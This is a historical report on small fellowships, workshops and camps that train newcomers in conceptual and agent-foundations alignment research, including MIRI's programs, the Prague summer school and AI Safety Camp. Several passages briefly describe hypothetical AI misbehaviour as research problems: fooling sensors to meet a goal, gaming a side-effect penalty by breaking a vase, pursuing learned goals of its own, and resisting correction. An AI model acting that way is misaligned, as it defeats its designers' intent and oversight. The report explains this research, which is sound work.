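# Small incubators and fellowships for conceptual and agent-foundations alignment research

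## What these programs are and what they try to produce

Since about 2018, a handful of small programs have tried to turn newcomers into researchers on the theory of AI alignment. They lasted from a few days to several months, and some paid their participants while others relied on volunteers. Their organisers had roughly the same goal of producing people who could do original work in a subject with few teachers, no standard textbook and open disagreement about what counts as progress.

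AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. The problem exists because engineers don't write a modern AI system's behaviour by hand. They choose an objective, a learning algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers until the system scores well on it, and the engineers then have to find out what they have made. The system may score well because it aims at what they wanted, or because it aims at something else that happened to earn the same score in training. The difference is a nuisance in a weak system, but alignment researchers worry that systems more capable than people could pursue the wrong aim competently and resist correction. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces the modern field to the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago.

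### Conceptual research and agent foundations

Much alignment research today consists of experiments on existing models, such as training a language model and then looking for structure inside it or trying to make it misbehave. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (Adam Shimi, 2021) classifies such work as applied. It distinguishes this from conceptual alignment research, which advances the field mainly by clarifying problems and proposing approaches, on topics such as deception by AI systems, power-seeking and abstraction. The distinction applies to pieces of research rather than people, since one person can do both. Shimi also thought the field had shifted toward applied work. MIRI, whose work was conceptual, was nearly the whole field when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, but by 2021 applied research had far more people,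 papers and prestige.

Agent foundations is the most mathematical part of conceptual alignment research. It studies what agents, goals, optimization and world models are, in order to inform alignment. An agent here is anything that tries to bring about what it wants. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) defines the field narrowly, as the theory of how intelligent agents should make decisions. The topic page *Agent foundations* on the Alignment Forum, a website where much of this research appears, lists more topics, starting with more basic confusions.

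One item on that list concerns what happens to an AI's goal when its model of the world changes. Suppose someone wants an AI to make as much diamond as possible. The goal has to be about the world and not about the AI's own observations, or the AI could satisfy it by fooling its sensors. So the designer describes diamond in the terms of a physical theory, such as classical physics. If the AI later learns that quantum mechanics is the better theory, the objects in that description no longer exist in its model of the world, and the goal may refer to nothing. The designer would need a general method, which nobody has, for the AI to match its old concept to something in its new model.

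Another item concerns an agent that builds a more capable successor. The agent wants the successor to keep its goals, but it cannot predict exactly what the successor will think without already being as smart. It therefore has to reason abstractly about which properties of a design will survive. This is a simplified version of humanity's position when building an AI.

A third question is whether a system that reliably achieves many different goals must contain a model of its world, or whether a large enough set of good reactions would be sufficient. This matters for safety because an overseer could try to extract and inspect such a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) gave a partial answer in *General agents contain world models*, proving that agents that handle multi-step goals in a simplified class of environments must contain one.

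Rob Bensinger of MIRI, replying to Shimi, explained that MIRI came to puzzles like these while trying to sketch how one would align a very capable AI. Problems about self-reference and counterfactuals got in the way at once, so its researchers set out to clear those up and then return to the sketch. Bensinger did not expect the finished approach to look like decision theory. He argued only that people who are confused about such basic matters are badly placed to find the approach, much as someone unsure whether chess is computable would be badly placed to design a chess program.

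Agent-foundations research differs from experimental work in more than its use of mathematics. Alex Altair, who co-leads Dovetail, a small agent-foundations research group, writes in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025) that being asked which experiments he plans feels like being asked why he has not soldered a prototype. He argues that scientists ordinarily observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, whereas with AI they already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, but not which phenomena will follow. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, building one as a test would be far too dangerous, and in his view present models do not show the relevant behaviour. His precedent is Alan Turing, who worked out what computation is in 1936 without laboratory work.

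A long comment under Altair's essay disputes nearly all of this. The commenter argues that humans and current AI models are both partly agent-like, and that anyone can query the models cheaply and repeatedly. The commenter asks why we should trust a theory of agency about the first dangerous system if it makes no predictions about humans or current models. The commenter also suspects that computation was a lucky case, one of the few intuitive notions with a clean formal definition. I think this second point is harder to answer, because the field is still trying to find out whether agency has such a definition.

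Researchers also disagree about whether such theory helps with systems built by deep learning, the method behind today's leading models. At a workshop in March 2026, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals remain disconnected from how modern systems are trained and deployed, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the host, FAR.AI. Dovetail (2025) says in its call for fellows that none of its research involves machine learning as such, but that its theorems should still apply to machine-learning systems.

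### Why newcomers are hard to train

Alignment theory is pre-paradigmatic, Thomas Kuhn's term for a field whose researchers do not yet agree on its central problems, concepts or standards of progress. A physics student, by contrast, gets textbooks, exercises with known answers and a supervisor who can recognise a good result. It is also unclear what agreement in alignment theory would look like. In a dialogue on the subject, Altair and Elizabeth, who were considering a joint study of how chaos theory became a field, start from the difficulty that agent foundations is more like mathematics than science, so a "paradigm" might only be a set of methods that people agree solve problems.

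Wrong ideas also take a long time to identify. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, sorts research by how people check it. They check some work by whether a number goes up, and normal science, in which he includes mathematics, by experiments and proofs. In conceptual research they have to rely on "just thinking about it", and he considers humanity's record there much weaker. Agent foundations does not fit neatly into one of his categories. Anyone with the training can check a proof, but no proof shows that the definitions in the theorem capture what people mean by an agent or a goal. Dovetail describes most of its ideas as "pre-mathematical", meaning that the first task is to find the right formalism. A newcomer can therefore spend months on correct mathematics about the wrong object, and only the judgment of colleagues can reveal the mistake.

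In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment theorist John Wentworth (2024) imagines two graduates who enter the field through a training program or a short grant. Alice takes on a hard problem, how to get an AI to report what it knows. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on an easier problem, produces small but tangible outputs, and keeps his funding. If this happens across the field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those are the important ones. Wentworth calls this streetlighting, after the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because that is where the light is. One reviewer of the essay answered that much of this "streetlighting" is a sensible choice of tractable problems, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in the training programs. The reviewer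 may well be right about the field at large. But the example still points to a problem for programs that support theoretical research, because a program that counts alumni with outputs would rate Bob a success and Alice a loss, even if her judgment was better.

Newcomers also have few people to learn from and little time. Dovetail tells applicants to its ten-week fellowship that "No one is an expert in agent foundations". It estimates that a newcomer needs roughly six weeks to learn enough background to begin original work, which leaves about four for research. It also warns that results on its kind of question usually take longer than ten weeks, and asks for a write-up instead.

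Participants need to know the mathematics before those six weeks begin. Dovetail takes undergraduates, but only those ready to start at graduate level. Wentworth puts the required ability and knowledge at about the level of a physics postdoc, though he doesn't require the credentials (he has only an undergraduate degree himself). He says that he has tried training people and found no substitute for years of technical study. If he is right, a program of a few weeks or months cannot turn just anyone into a theorist, but it can select people who already have most of the skills and introduce them to the problems.

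Universities do little of this work. Shimi pointed out that applied researchers use skills that universities teach, such as programming and machine learning, while the conceptual side depended on the few people who had "bashed their heads long enough against the Alignment Forum". He wrote in 2021 that the main machine-learning conferences almost never accepted conceptual work, and that a place in a workshop counts for little towards a job or tenure. The claim about conferences is no longer quite true, since Richens and colleagues published their theorem at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. But theirs was a finished proof from a team at Google DeepMind, and a beginner is more likely to have a half-formed proposal.

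### Formats and funders

Organisers have responded to these difficulties with quite different designs. A major difference is whether the program gives participants an existing research agenda, meaning a stated set of problems and methods that one researcher or group pursues over years. In an apprenticeship, newcomers work on problems within a senior researcher's agenda, while an incubator helps participants form and fund their own research directions. Refine, a 2022 incubator in London, was based on the view that nobody was offering this to conceptual researchers. The table lists the main formats.

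| Format | What goes in | What should come out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer school or workshop | Days or weeks of teaching and discussion in a group | People who know the open problems and know each other | MIRI's workshops; the Prague summer school; AFFINE, a month of peer teaching in 2026 |
| Volunteer project team | Spare-time work by a few people on one question | A write-up, and some idea of who should continue | AI Safety Camp's theory teams |
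| Agenda-based hire | A salary and a set of existing problems | Results within that agenda | ALTER, a nonprofit that hires for Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda |
| Incubator | A stipend, criticism and freedom to choose a problem | A new direction that a funder will support | Refine |
| Fellowship | A stipend, a fixed term and a mentor or group | A piece of research, sometimes a longer post | Dovetail |
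| Conference | A venue and several days of talks | Collaborations, and news of other people's results | Iliad, a theory conference first held in 2024 |
| Independent grant | Money for one person, with no program around it | The work that the person proposed | A grant to a self-directed researcher |

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to base alignment on a mathematical theory of learning agents. The categories overlap in practice. Dovetail, for instance, treats its fellowship as an extended work trial and keeps some fellows on for a year. Participants who go through a program together, called a cohort, can also give each other some of the criticism they would otherwise get from a supervisor. Holders of independent grants have to find that criticism elsewhere. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, a researcher who has worked independently since the beginning of 2022 compares the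 stage and scope of the work to the start of a PhD.

People usually compare all these programs to MATS, a large mentorship program for alignment researchers that was originally called SERI MATS.

Three funders recur in the history of the small programs. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gives grants to individuals and small projects in AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grantmaking process that directs money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has paid for alignment theory through its Safeguarded AI programme. An ARIA grant financed the fellowships that Dovetail advertised in 2025.

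## MIRI's training programs and their end around 2020

From 2014, MIRI trained newcomers as well as doing its own research. It held a summer program for people who might work on its theoretical problems, ran short workshops for programmers, and paid the expenses of local study groups. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches techniques for clearer reasoning, helped run the summer program and the workshops. Neither the program nor the workshops appear to have run since early 2020, and MIRI does not seem to have explained why.

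### The summer program

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program began in July 2015 as a three-week course arranged at short notice. It ran once a year until 2019. CFAR advertised the 2017 edition as the *AI Summer Fellows Program*, and by then it lasted two weeks or slightly longer.

Competition for places grew quickly. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), 50 people applied for 20 places in 2017, and more than 170 applied for 30 places in 2018. The last edition ran from August 9 to 24, 2019. Applications closed at the end of March, and the organisers interviewed finalists in April. Participants had to live at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco, and keep the two weeks clear of other commitments. Food and lodging were free.

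CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) describes a program combining CFAR's rationality course, a broad introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety, and several days of research on open questions alongside MIRI staff. The 2018 edition, called the *AI Summer Fellows Program* as in 2017, also included crash courses in decision theory, logical uncertainty and reflection. Logical uncertainty is the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Reflection concerns agents that reason about themselves, such as an agent that must design its own successor.

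Towards the end of the program, all participants spent a day writing up ideas for the Alignment Forum. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) lists 28 posts from July 10, 2018. The next year's group wrote 34 in less than 24 hours, according to *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #2*. At least four of those were by John Wentworth (Pace, 2019, *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*), who later wrote the essay on streetlighting. One of his posts proposed representing any computable function as a diagram of causes and effects, to look inside the "black boxes" that theorists call agents.

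These numbers show that the participants had ideas and could write them down, but not how many of the ideas were good. MIRI's assessments were brief. It thought the 2018 group had got further into alignment problems than earlier groups and had started more collaborations, and its *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) called the program's last edition "very successful".

Joar Skalse, who wrote a post at the 2018 program, co-authored *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), an influential paper on how training can produce a system that pursues a goal of its own. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, who co-authored both works, considered it as important an exposition of the difficulties of alignment as MIRI's own "Embedded Agency". Alex Appel was a MIRI intern in the summer of 2018, when the interns also attended the program, and then worked with Vanessa Kosoy on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason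 when none of one's hypotheses is exactly true. But Appel was already working for MIRI, and nothing in MIRI's posts shows that either the paper or the work on infra-Bayesianism began at the summer program.

### The workshops for programmers

In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research alongside agent foundations. It involved building software, much of it in Haskell, and MIRI wanted about ten new research staff within two years. It looked for them mainly through the AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops, which began in February 2018. MIRI and CFAR held eight workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019. About 15 people attended each one, in Bodega Bay, for four or five days, and MIRI paid for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world.

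The curriculum was roughly half about reasoning and half about alignment. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes days of talks, classes, discussions and walks, with games or a night hike in the evening. In *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, a participant named Arthur recalls 70-minute sessions with 20-minute breaks between them. The staff split participants into small groups and repeated each session for every group so that people could talk with the instructor. In one session, Anna Salamon of CFAR asked them to list reasons why thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea. Participants also did a good deal of "circling", a group exercise in which people try to describe what they are feeling at that moment.

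Arthur, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory, had applied for a job at MIRI. Before the workshop he took a multiple-choice test, had two calls of an hour each with a MIRI researcher, and did a two-day programming task, for which MIRI paid him well. Half a week after the workshop, MIRI turned him down. He enjoyed the company at the workshop and appreciated how carefully the staff treated people who might find the subject frightening. But he found most of the talks on AI too general to respond to, and he disliked having to be open about his feelings in front of people who were deciding whether to hire him.

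Buck Shlegeris, the recruiter, replied that Arthur had misunderstood several things, but he agreed about the awkwardness and wished he knew how to reduce it. He also confirmed that the workshop had decided the matter. He had suspected that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to start right away, and had invited him as a gamble. So for at least some participants, the workshop was both a course and the last round of a job interview.

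The workshops worked reasonably well as a recruiting tool. MIRI (2019) told donors that December that it typically found the people it hired or gave job trials through the workshops. CFAR (2019) counted six graduates whom MIRI had hired, over two years in which MIRI's research staff grew by eight. Other graduates went to OpenAI's alignment team, the research organisation Ought and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. CFAR knew of 12 graduates in total who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, three of whom had since left those positions. It believed the workshops had played a real part in nine of the 12 cases.

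Sixteen workshops of 15 people make about 240 places, so roughly one place in twenty had led to such a job or internship by the end of 2019. The rate per person was somewhat higher because some people came repeatedly. Edward Kmett, a Haskell programmer on MIRI's staff, had been to eight or ten. CFAR also expected some effects to take a couple of years to appear. But the figure of nine is based on the organisers' own judgment, and CFAR admitted that neither its staff nor the participants could say with much confidence what would have happened without the workshops.

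The 2018 review gives costs for two smaller programs from that year, but no separate cost for the workshops. An internship program cost around $170,000 for nine interns, who stayed about two and a half months each. Two other people received a total of $54,000 to retrain for alignment work, and one of them, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI.

CFAR also warned its donors that its work had mostly benefited MIRI, so anyone who thought little of MIRI's research should think less of CFAR's results. A year later, MIRI's leaders gave up on the research they had most wanted programmers for.

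### The local groups

MIRIx was the cheapest of the programs and lasted the longest. MIRI launched it in May 2014 to fund workshops that mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers organised for themselves (MIRI 2014). A workshop could be an evening of reading MIRI papers with friends, followed by dinner, or several days of research on one problem. MIRI reimbursed the expenses and sometimes sent a researcher to the first meeting. The program had no cohort and no fixed length.

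Some of these events were not for newcomers. At one hosted by FHI, guests including Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano and Toby Ord commented on MIRI's technical agenda. But MIRI also hoped to find people through the groups whom it could hire or invite to its main workshops. In March, MIRI (2019) published a guide to running a research group and reported new activity in Irvine, Seattle and Vancouver. The Irvine organiser, Daniel Herrmann, had been at the 2018 summer program. Vladimir Mikulik, another co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, was the contact for the Oxford group, and Kosoy was also listed as a contact. MIRI does not seem to have counted how many people the groups brought into the field.

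MIRI lists 15 groups on its MIRIx page, under a notice that it discontinued the program as of 2024. In the notice, MIRI thanks the organisers but gives no reason. A former staff member had earlier described MIRIx as one of several things MIRI was "only barely" maintaining. The contact for Canberra, for instance, had moved to Britain. The groups may well have become inactive long before the notice went up.

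### Why the programs stopped

In December 2019 MIRI was still planning to expand. It expected to run ten AIRCS workshops in 2020 and to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021, and it was considering a shorter version of the summer program. The summer program never returned, and MIRI apparently never announced its end. The last AIRCS workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic, and MIRI's page does not clearly explain why they stopped. According to the page, as of 2023 MIRI was not actively planning any more workshops.

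The pandemic is the obvious explanation for the first interruption. MIRI could hardly have flown in participants from several countries to share a house in the spring of 2020. That March, it moved most of its work from Berkeley to more rural areas, where many of its researchers lived together in quarantine groups. This does not explain why the workshops had not resumed by 2023.

MIRI was not short of money either. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) put the year's spending at slightly more than $7.4 million, above the forecast, and donors had given so much that MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter. CFAR was in a weaker position. At the end of 2019, it had about a year's funds, and its long-term funding was uncertain. Its staff spent about a third of their working days at workshops, and five of the 13 long-term employees who had left said burnout was a substantial part of the reason.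 CFAR had planned to continue, but it could have struggled to keep up the pace even without a pandemic.

The December 2020 update was mainly about MIRI's research. The 2017 work had sought new foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing their main efforts there. He was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Some staff were leaving, and the leadership was looking for a new plan.

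MIRI does not mention the summer program, AIRCS or MIRIx in the update, so any connection is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for AIRCS, since MIRI had little reason to recruit more programmers while winding down the project that needed them. The end of the summer program is harder to explain. The program trained mathematicians for agent foundations, which MIRI had not abandoned, and in the same update MIRI named two pieces of theory, one of them infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting public work of the year. MIRI also still saw value in residential events. Its staff had noticed that small retreats produce unusually good conversations, and they wanted their workplace to be more like a retreat.

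An applicant's account supports the view that the pandemic was only part of the explanation. In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next*, Viktoriya describes applying for a programming job that February and completing an extra task that Shlegeris had suggested. Two months later he told her that COVID had disrupted hiring and that he would put her on a list of people to contact when it resumed. She never heard from MIRI about the job again, although it hired at least three other people in the meantime. She guesses that MIRI had stopped needing programmers by the end of February 2020 and that the pandemic was a convenient excuse.

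The date seems too early, given what MIRI was telling donors two months before. Her suspicion is more plausible for later in the year. There is also a more ordinary explanation. A former employee replied that MIRI had no system for checking whether it had forgotten applicants, and that many waited a long time or never got an answer.

MIRI's turn to policy came too late to have ended the workshops. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI made policy and communications its top focus after what it called several years of reorienting. The change may be related to the closure of MIRIx that year, though MIRI did not make the connection, and it helps explain why no new program for theorists followed. MIRI's next planned fellowship, for early 2026, was in technical governance. yams, Barnett and colleagues (2025) announced eight weeks of mostly remote work at $1,200 a week.

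### What remained in 2021

A newcomer to alignment theory in 2021 could still join AI Safety Camp or apply for a grant to work alone. They could also study material such as MIRI's guide for research groups and Garrabrant's exercises on the basic tools of agent foundations. For personal teaching, they had to find a willing researcher. Evan Hubinger of MIRI began mentoring Adam Shimi and Mark Xu in 2020, and each mentee published a post. Shimi started Refine in 2022, partly to fill this gap.

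Viktoriya had less luck when she asked for help on the forum LessWrong in 2021. Shlegeris gave her general advice about finding a job in AI safety. Salamon offered to talk to her but did not answer her messages. She took an ordinary machine-learning job in Germany and entered the field later through SERI MATS.

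## The Prague summer school and AI Safety Camp's theory teams, from 2018

Two programs related to MIRI's workshops, the Human-aligned AI Summer School and AI Safety Camp, began later, in 2018. Both brought people to Prague that year and continued after MIRI's programs had ended. Their organisers and participants overlapped a good deal, but their formats were almost opposites. According to a comment under *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, an attendee's account of the first school, the school had talks, coffee breaks and a structured program, which left little time for independent research. The comment describes the camp as having plenty of time for research, but no university behind it, no talks by senior researchers and no coffee breaks.

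### The summer school

The school did not run every year at first. The fourth edition was held in July 2024, six years after the first, and the fifth and sixth followed in July 2025 and July 2026. Each of these three lasted four days. Privacy Salon's *Human-aligned AI Summer School*, an undated listing for one edition, gives the venue as the Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University. The centre also houses the Alignment of Complex Systems group, whose leader, Jan Kulveit, spoke at the 2025 school. Tomáš Gavenčiak, a researcher in theoretical computer science and AI safety, posted the call for the 2026 edition.

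The organisers look for PhD students, machine-learning researchers working outside universities and "talented students". They expect everyone to understand current machine learning and some of the theory behind it. For the edition that Privacy Salon listed, they also encouraged applications from people in fields such as evolutionary biology, behavioural economics and statistical mechanics. They review applications as they arrive and do not announce a number of places. In late June 2025, a month before the start, they still had room and asked readers to help find more good participants. The school was evidently easier to get into than MIRI's summer program was in 2018.

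The first school offered about 15 hours of talks, much of it on theory. Abram Demski gave two lectures on agent foundations. The first compared two sets of axioms for rational choice. Under the less familiar set, an agent's preferences do not determine its probabilities and values separately, which is a problem for designs that rely on ordinary probabilistic updating. Several listeners, including the one who wrote the account, had to ask him afterwards what the talk had meant. The second lecture was more general and surveyed the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

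Two more lectures covered bounded rationality, the study of how an agent should act when information and computing power are limited. Daniel Braun treated a decision as a search that takes effort. An agent begins with a broad set of options B and narrows it to a smaller set A, with effort proportional to the information this takes, −log P(A|B). Narrowing 1,024 equally likely options to one takes 10 bits, while narrowing them to a shortlist of 32 takes five. If the best option is barely better than a typical one on the shortlist, the agent does well to stop there and pick any of them. Daniel Filan then argued that people plan in layers, with large steps first and details later, so their mistakes follow a pattern and are not just random. Both points matter for teaching an AI human values by having it observe human behaviour, because an AI that did not account for these limits could mistake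 a shortcut in someone's thinking for a preference.

Filan also lectured on that kind of learning, and Victoria Krakovna spoke about preventing side effects. One simple method is to penalise an AI for every difference between the actual world and the world as it would have been if the AI had done nothing. But an AI rewarded for saving a vase that was about to break can collect the reward, then break the vase to remove the penalty. Krakovna's alternative penalises actions that make other states of the world harder to reach. It penalises breaking the vase because nobody can then get back to a world where the vase is whole.

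The later programs look quite different.

| Edition | Agency and bounded rationality | Interaction between agents | Other technical topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Two lectures on agent foundations, two on bounded rationality | Games between one human and one AI, as part of value learning | Learning values from behaviour; side effects |
| 2024 | Alignment theory, one of six topics | One of six topics | Training, evaluating and interpreting language models |
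| 2025 | Part of one area out of three | Part of the same area | Evaluations, interpretability, oversight of AI systems, models made to misbehave for study |
| 2026 | No topic of its own | One of five topics | How developers shape a model after its main training; ways of understanding current AIs; similar concepts in different systems |

*Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* (2024) still listed theory as a separate topic, because it aims for deeper understanding and wider generality than work on current systems. A year later the organisers grouped theories of agency, bounded rationality and cooperation under "foundational frameworks". *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* (2026) no longer listed agency or bounded rationality as topics. Some of the old material remained in other forms. The organisers planned to review the classical arguments for AI risk, including the worry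 that training could produce a system with a goal of its own, and check each against a decade of evidence. They also included the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different learning systems settle on similar concepts of the world, which theorists had been studying for years.

Interaction between agents became more prominent over the same period. In 2018 the topic was a game in which one human teaches one AI what to value. The 2026 school was to cover what alignment could mean for a whole civilisation of AIs, people and institutions. Kulveit's interests may have influenced this change. According to PAIR, a camp he directed in 2023 and 2024, his work includes hierarchical agency, the study of agents made up of smaller agents. The growth in sessions on language models is unsurprising, since there was hardly anything of the kind to examine in 2018. The lists of topics do not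 show how many hours each subject got, and the 2018 account leaves out some talks, but it is clear enough that a newcomer who wanted an introduction to agent foundations would have got more of it in Prague in 2018 than in 2026.

Four days of lectures can teach a trained person which problems exist and who works on them, but they give little practice in choosing the right definitions. After the school, the 2018 attendee could describe a dozen technical ideas in some detail and list open questions about several of them. Three days later, though, the memories were already fading, and the attendee did not know how much would last. The organisers describe the school as a place to teach "approaches and frameworks", with some workshops and time to think up projects. Anyone who wanted to carry out such a project had to go elsewhere, and AI Safety Camp was the obvious place.

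### How a camp project works

Linda Linsefors initiated the first AI Safety Camp and has run later ones with Remmelt Ellen, another co-founder. The Prague camp of October 2018 was free and lasted ten days, during which participants worked in groups on narrowly defined projects. One of the areas was "MIRI-style" agent foundations, with topics such as decision theory and how an agent can keep its own parts from working against it. By 2022 the camps had become online and part-time.

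A project now begins with a research lead, who need not be well known. Anyone can apply to lead one, but they must submit a written plan, which the organisers help with if necessary. Linsefors talks to every lead whose project she is considering. She accepts a project if the plan is reasonable, the possible harm is not too great, and the lead has a consistent account of how the work could reduce the risk from AI. Ellen chooses projects separately. He believes nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe, so he takes only projects that aim to stop AI progress. Most of the projects in early 2024 were Linsefors's.

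The organisers then help each lead find a team. Linsefors wants the plans to be detailed enough for applicants to decide which projects are worth their time. The teams work remotely for about three months, alongside jobs or studies. A member of one 2023 team put in around ten hours a week. The lead has to work on the project as well as supervise it. At the end, the teams present their findings at an online weekend, and some later publish a post or paper.

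Participants work on someone else's question, as they would in an apprenticeship rather than an incubator, but the project lead may be nearly as new to the field as they are. Linsefors acknowledges that this sounds unpromising, but argues that proposing and leading one project is much easier than mentoring people in general, and that a lead who does a share of the work makes up for some of the missing experience. The arrangement also avoids the shortage of established mentors. MATS draws its mentors from a small pool of well-known researchers. Even when those researchers are busy, she estimates, dozens of others would be glad to have help with a project.

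### What the theory teams did

Fourteen teams formed for the 2023 camp. Several did theoretical or conceptual work, while others ran experiments on language models or drafted text for European safety standards.

Jeremy Gillen led a team of five on soft optimization, the idea that an AI should stop short of fully maximizing its goal. The aim is to avoid a problem called Goodhart's curse. When an agent picks the action with the highest estimated score, that action may be very good, or its score may be badly overestimated. The more actions the agent searches, the more likely it is to find one whose score is badly overestimated. One proposed remedy, the quantilizer, starts from an ordinary range of actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the best-scoring tenth (or some other fraction).

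The team began with the intuition that an agent should optimise softly because it is uncertain about its goal, but this uncertainty turned out not to be a sufficient reason. Suppose an agent assigns a probability pᵢ to each utility function Uᵢ that might be the right one. The expected utility of an action a is then Σ pᵢUᵢ(a), which already takes the uncertainty into account. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the agent does best on average by maximising this sum. So the case for soft optimisation has to come from the possibility that the probabilities are wrong.

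The team found that some agents are very sensitive to this kind of error. In an invented example, an agent can take a safe action worth 4, or a bold one worth 10 under one utility function and −500 under another. If the agent gives the second function a probability of 1%, the bold action has an expected value of 4.9, so the agent chooses it. If the right probability was 2%, the bold action's expected value was −0.2, and an error of one percentage point made the agent choose the wrong action.

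Gillen's team spent most of its time on such toy cases and on the philosophy of agents, and wrote up the results in a post. The team did not produce a new algorithm for safe AI, but it found out why its starting idea could not work as first stated and replaced it with a better question: what must an agent know about its goal for maximising to be a mistake from its designer's point of view? This kind of progress is normal in conceptual research but hard to count.

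A second team, under Robert Kralisch, assessed two broad strategies for alignment research. One was to design AI systems whose architecture people can understand from the start. The team considered this promising but slow, because rigorous work would take far more time and manual labour than a camp could provide. The other strategy, "positive attractors", seemed to offer real chances of partial solutions, but the team worried that it would also encourage less safe research and attract people who were not careful enough. The team mainly produced judgments on where to work next, which could be useful, depending on the experience of the people making them.

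Linsefors herself led a team that studied how the brain produces human values. She hoped that if researchers understood why most people care about others, they might learn how to build an AI that does too. The four members surveyed work on value at different levels, from brains to social networks, and were still reading when the camp ended. One member wrote a post on a smaller question from the project, the difference between wanting something and liking it.

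Alex Altair's agent-foundations project is the most direct evidence on whether the camp's format suits theory. Altair, who later founded Dovetail, led a camp team partly to find out whether he should lead researchers. His volunteers spent most of the three months learning about AI safety and agent foundations, which left too little time for research. He thought the project had helped them anyway. One of them stayed on for the paid fellowship he started in 2024.

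A rough calculation suggests this was almost inevitable. Twelve weeks at ten hours a week is 120 hours, or three weeks of full-time work. If Dovetail is right that the background reading takes six weeks, a part-time team could spend its whole term on it and finish only half. Gillen's team got further, perhaps because its question was narrow and needed less preparation.

Altair also noticed that the camp projects that end in papers tend to centre on an experiment. A team can form a hypothesis, train a small model and analyse the results in three months, and may have a coherent paper even if the hypothesis was wrong. He thinks agent foundations research usually takes longer than that to produce anything useful to report.

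### The funding crisis

In early 2024, 130 people joined the camp's ninth edition, working on 26 projects on subjects from agent foundations to copyright litigation. Linsefors and Ellen organised it without funding. They announced that they had no savings left to do so again and that there would be no tenth edition unless they found money. They added that a program is hard to restart once its organisers have moved on.

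A private donor gave €5,000. Supporters had pledged another $7,000 on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, but would get it back unless pledges reached $28,000. A budget edition would cost $58,000, with $56,000 to pay two organisers for four months and $2,000 for software. That left out stipends for participants, continuous support for teams and time to evaluate the results. Even $28,000 might not have been enough to keep the camp's staff together. With only that much, Linsefors expected to try to hold one more edition of some kind and then probably quit.

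A budget edition of the camp would cost about $450 per person if it drew 130 people again. MIRI's nine interns in 2018 cost around $19,000 each, though they were paid and worked full-time. One person who had attended both the camp and MATS guessed that MATS cost about 50 times as much. He found MATS more useful but thought the camp was well worth its price, especially for people who wanted to test whether the work suited them before committing to it.

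These figures leave out the camp's largest input, the participants' time. If all 130 worked ten hours a week for twelve weeks, they gave 15,600 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Most of them would probably have spent that time on something other than alignment, so the field lost little. But whether the camp was worthwhile for the participants depends on how much they learned. Linsefors reported that one person from the previous edition regretted joining because other activities would have taught them more, but said she regularly met alumni who felt the opposite.

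The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had supported earlier camps. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, considered an application for what he thought was the 2023 edition and recommended against it. He was still happy with the earlier grants, but the camp was coming to depend more on its research leads, so he assessed the leads and their teams directly. He was unenthusiastic about nearly all of them. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but decided there were too few. He thought the leads were much worse than in past years, and that the success of earlier camps was therefore weak evidence about new ones.

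The LTFF had also raised its standard at the end of 2022 because less funding was available for such projects, according to *April 2023*, a report on the fund's grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Under the new standard, it would have turned down 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Habryka does not mention this in his account, and his doubts about the projects were strong enough to explain the refusal. The higher standard would still have made it harder for the camp to get money as a borderline case.

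### The dispute over quality

The appeal started an argument about whether the camp deserved to be saved. The main critic, a commenter named Thomas, thought there was an over 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing. He argued that MATS had improved and become more prestigious, so the camp could no longer expect to attract the best people. He also pointed out that all but two of the papers the organisers credited to the camp dated from 2021 or earlier. One of those two had appeared in a second-tier journal and the other at a conference workshop. He considered this too little output, since the last edition he counted had 52 participants.

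The list was weak evidence of a decline. It contained only eight papers, six from the camp's first four years and two from the next two. That is a fall from 1.5 papers a year to one, and a single extra paper in the later period would have cancelled it. Participants in the later cohorts could also have had work in progress. The organisers pointed to a longer list of about 50 outputs, many of them forum posts, and said they had never tried to get papers into selective venues.

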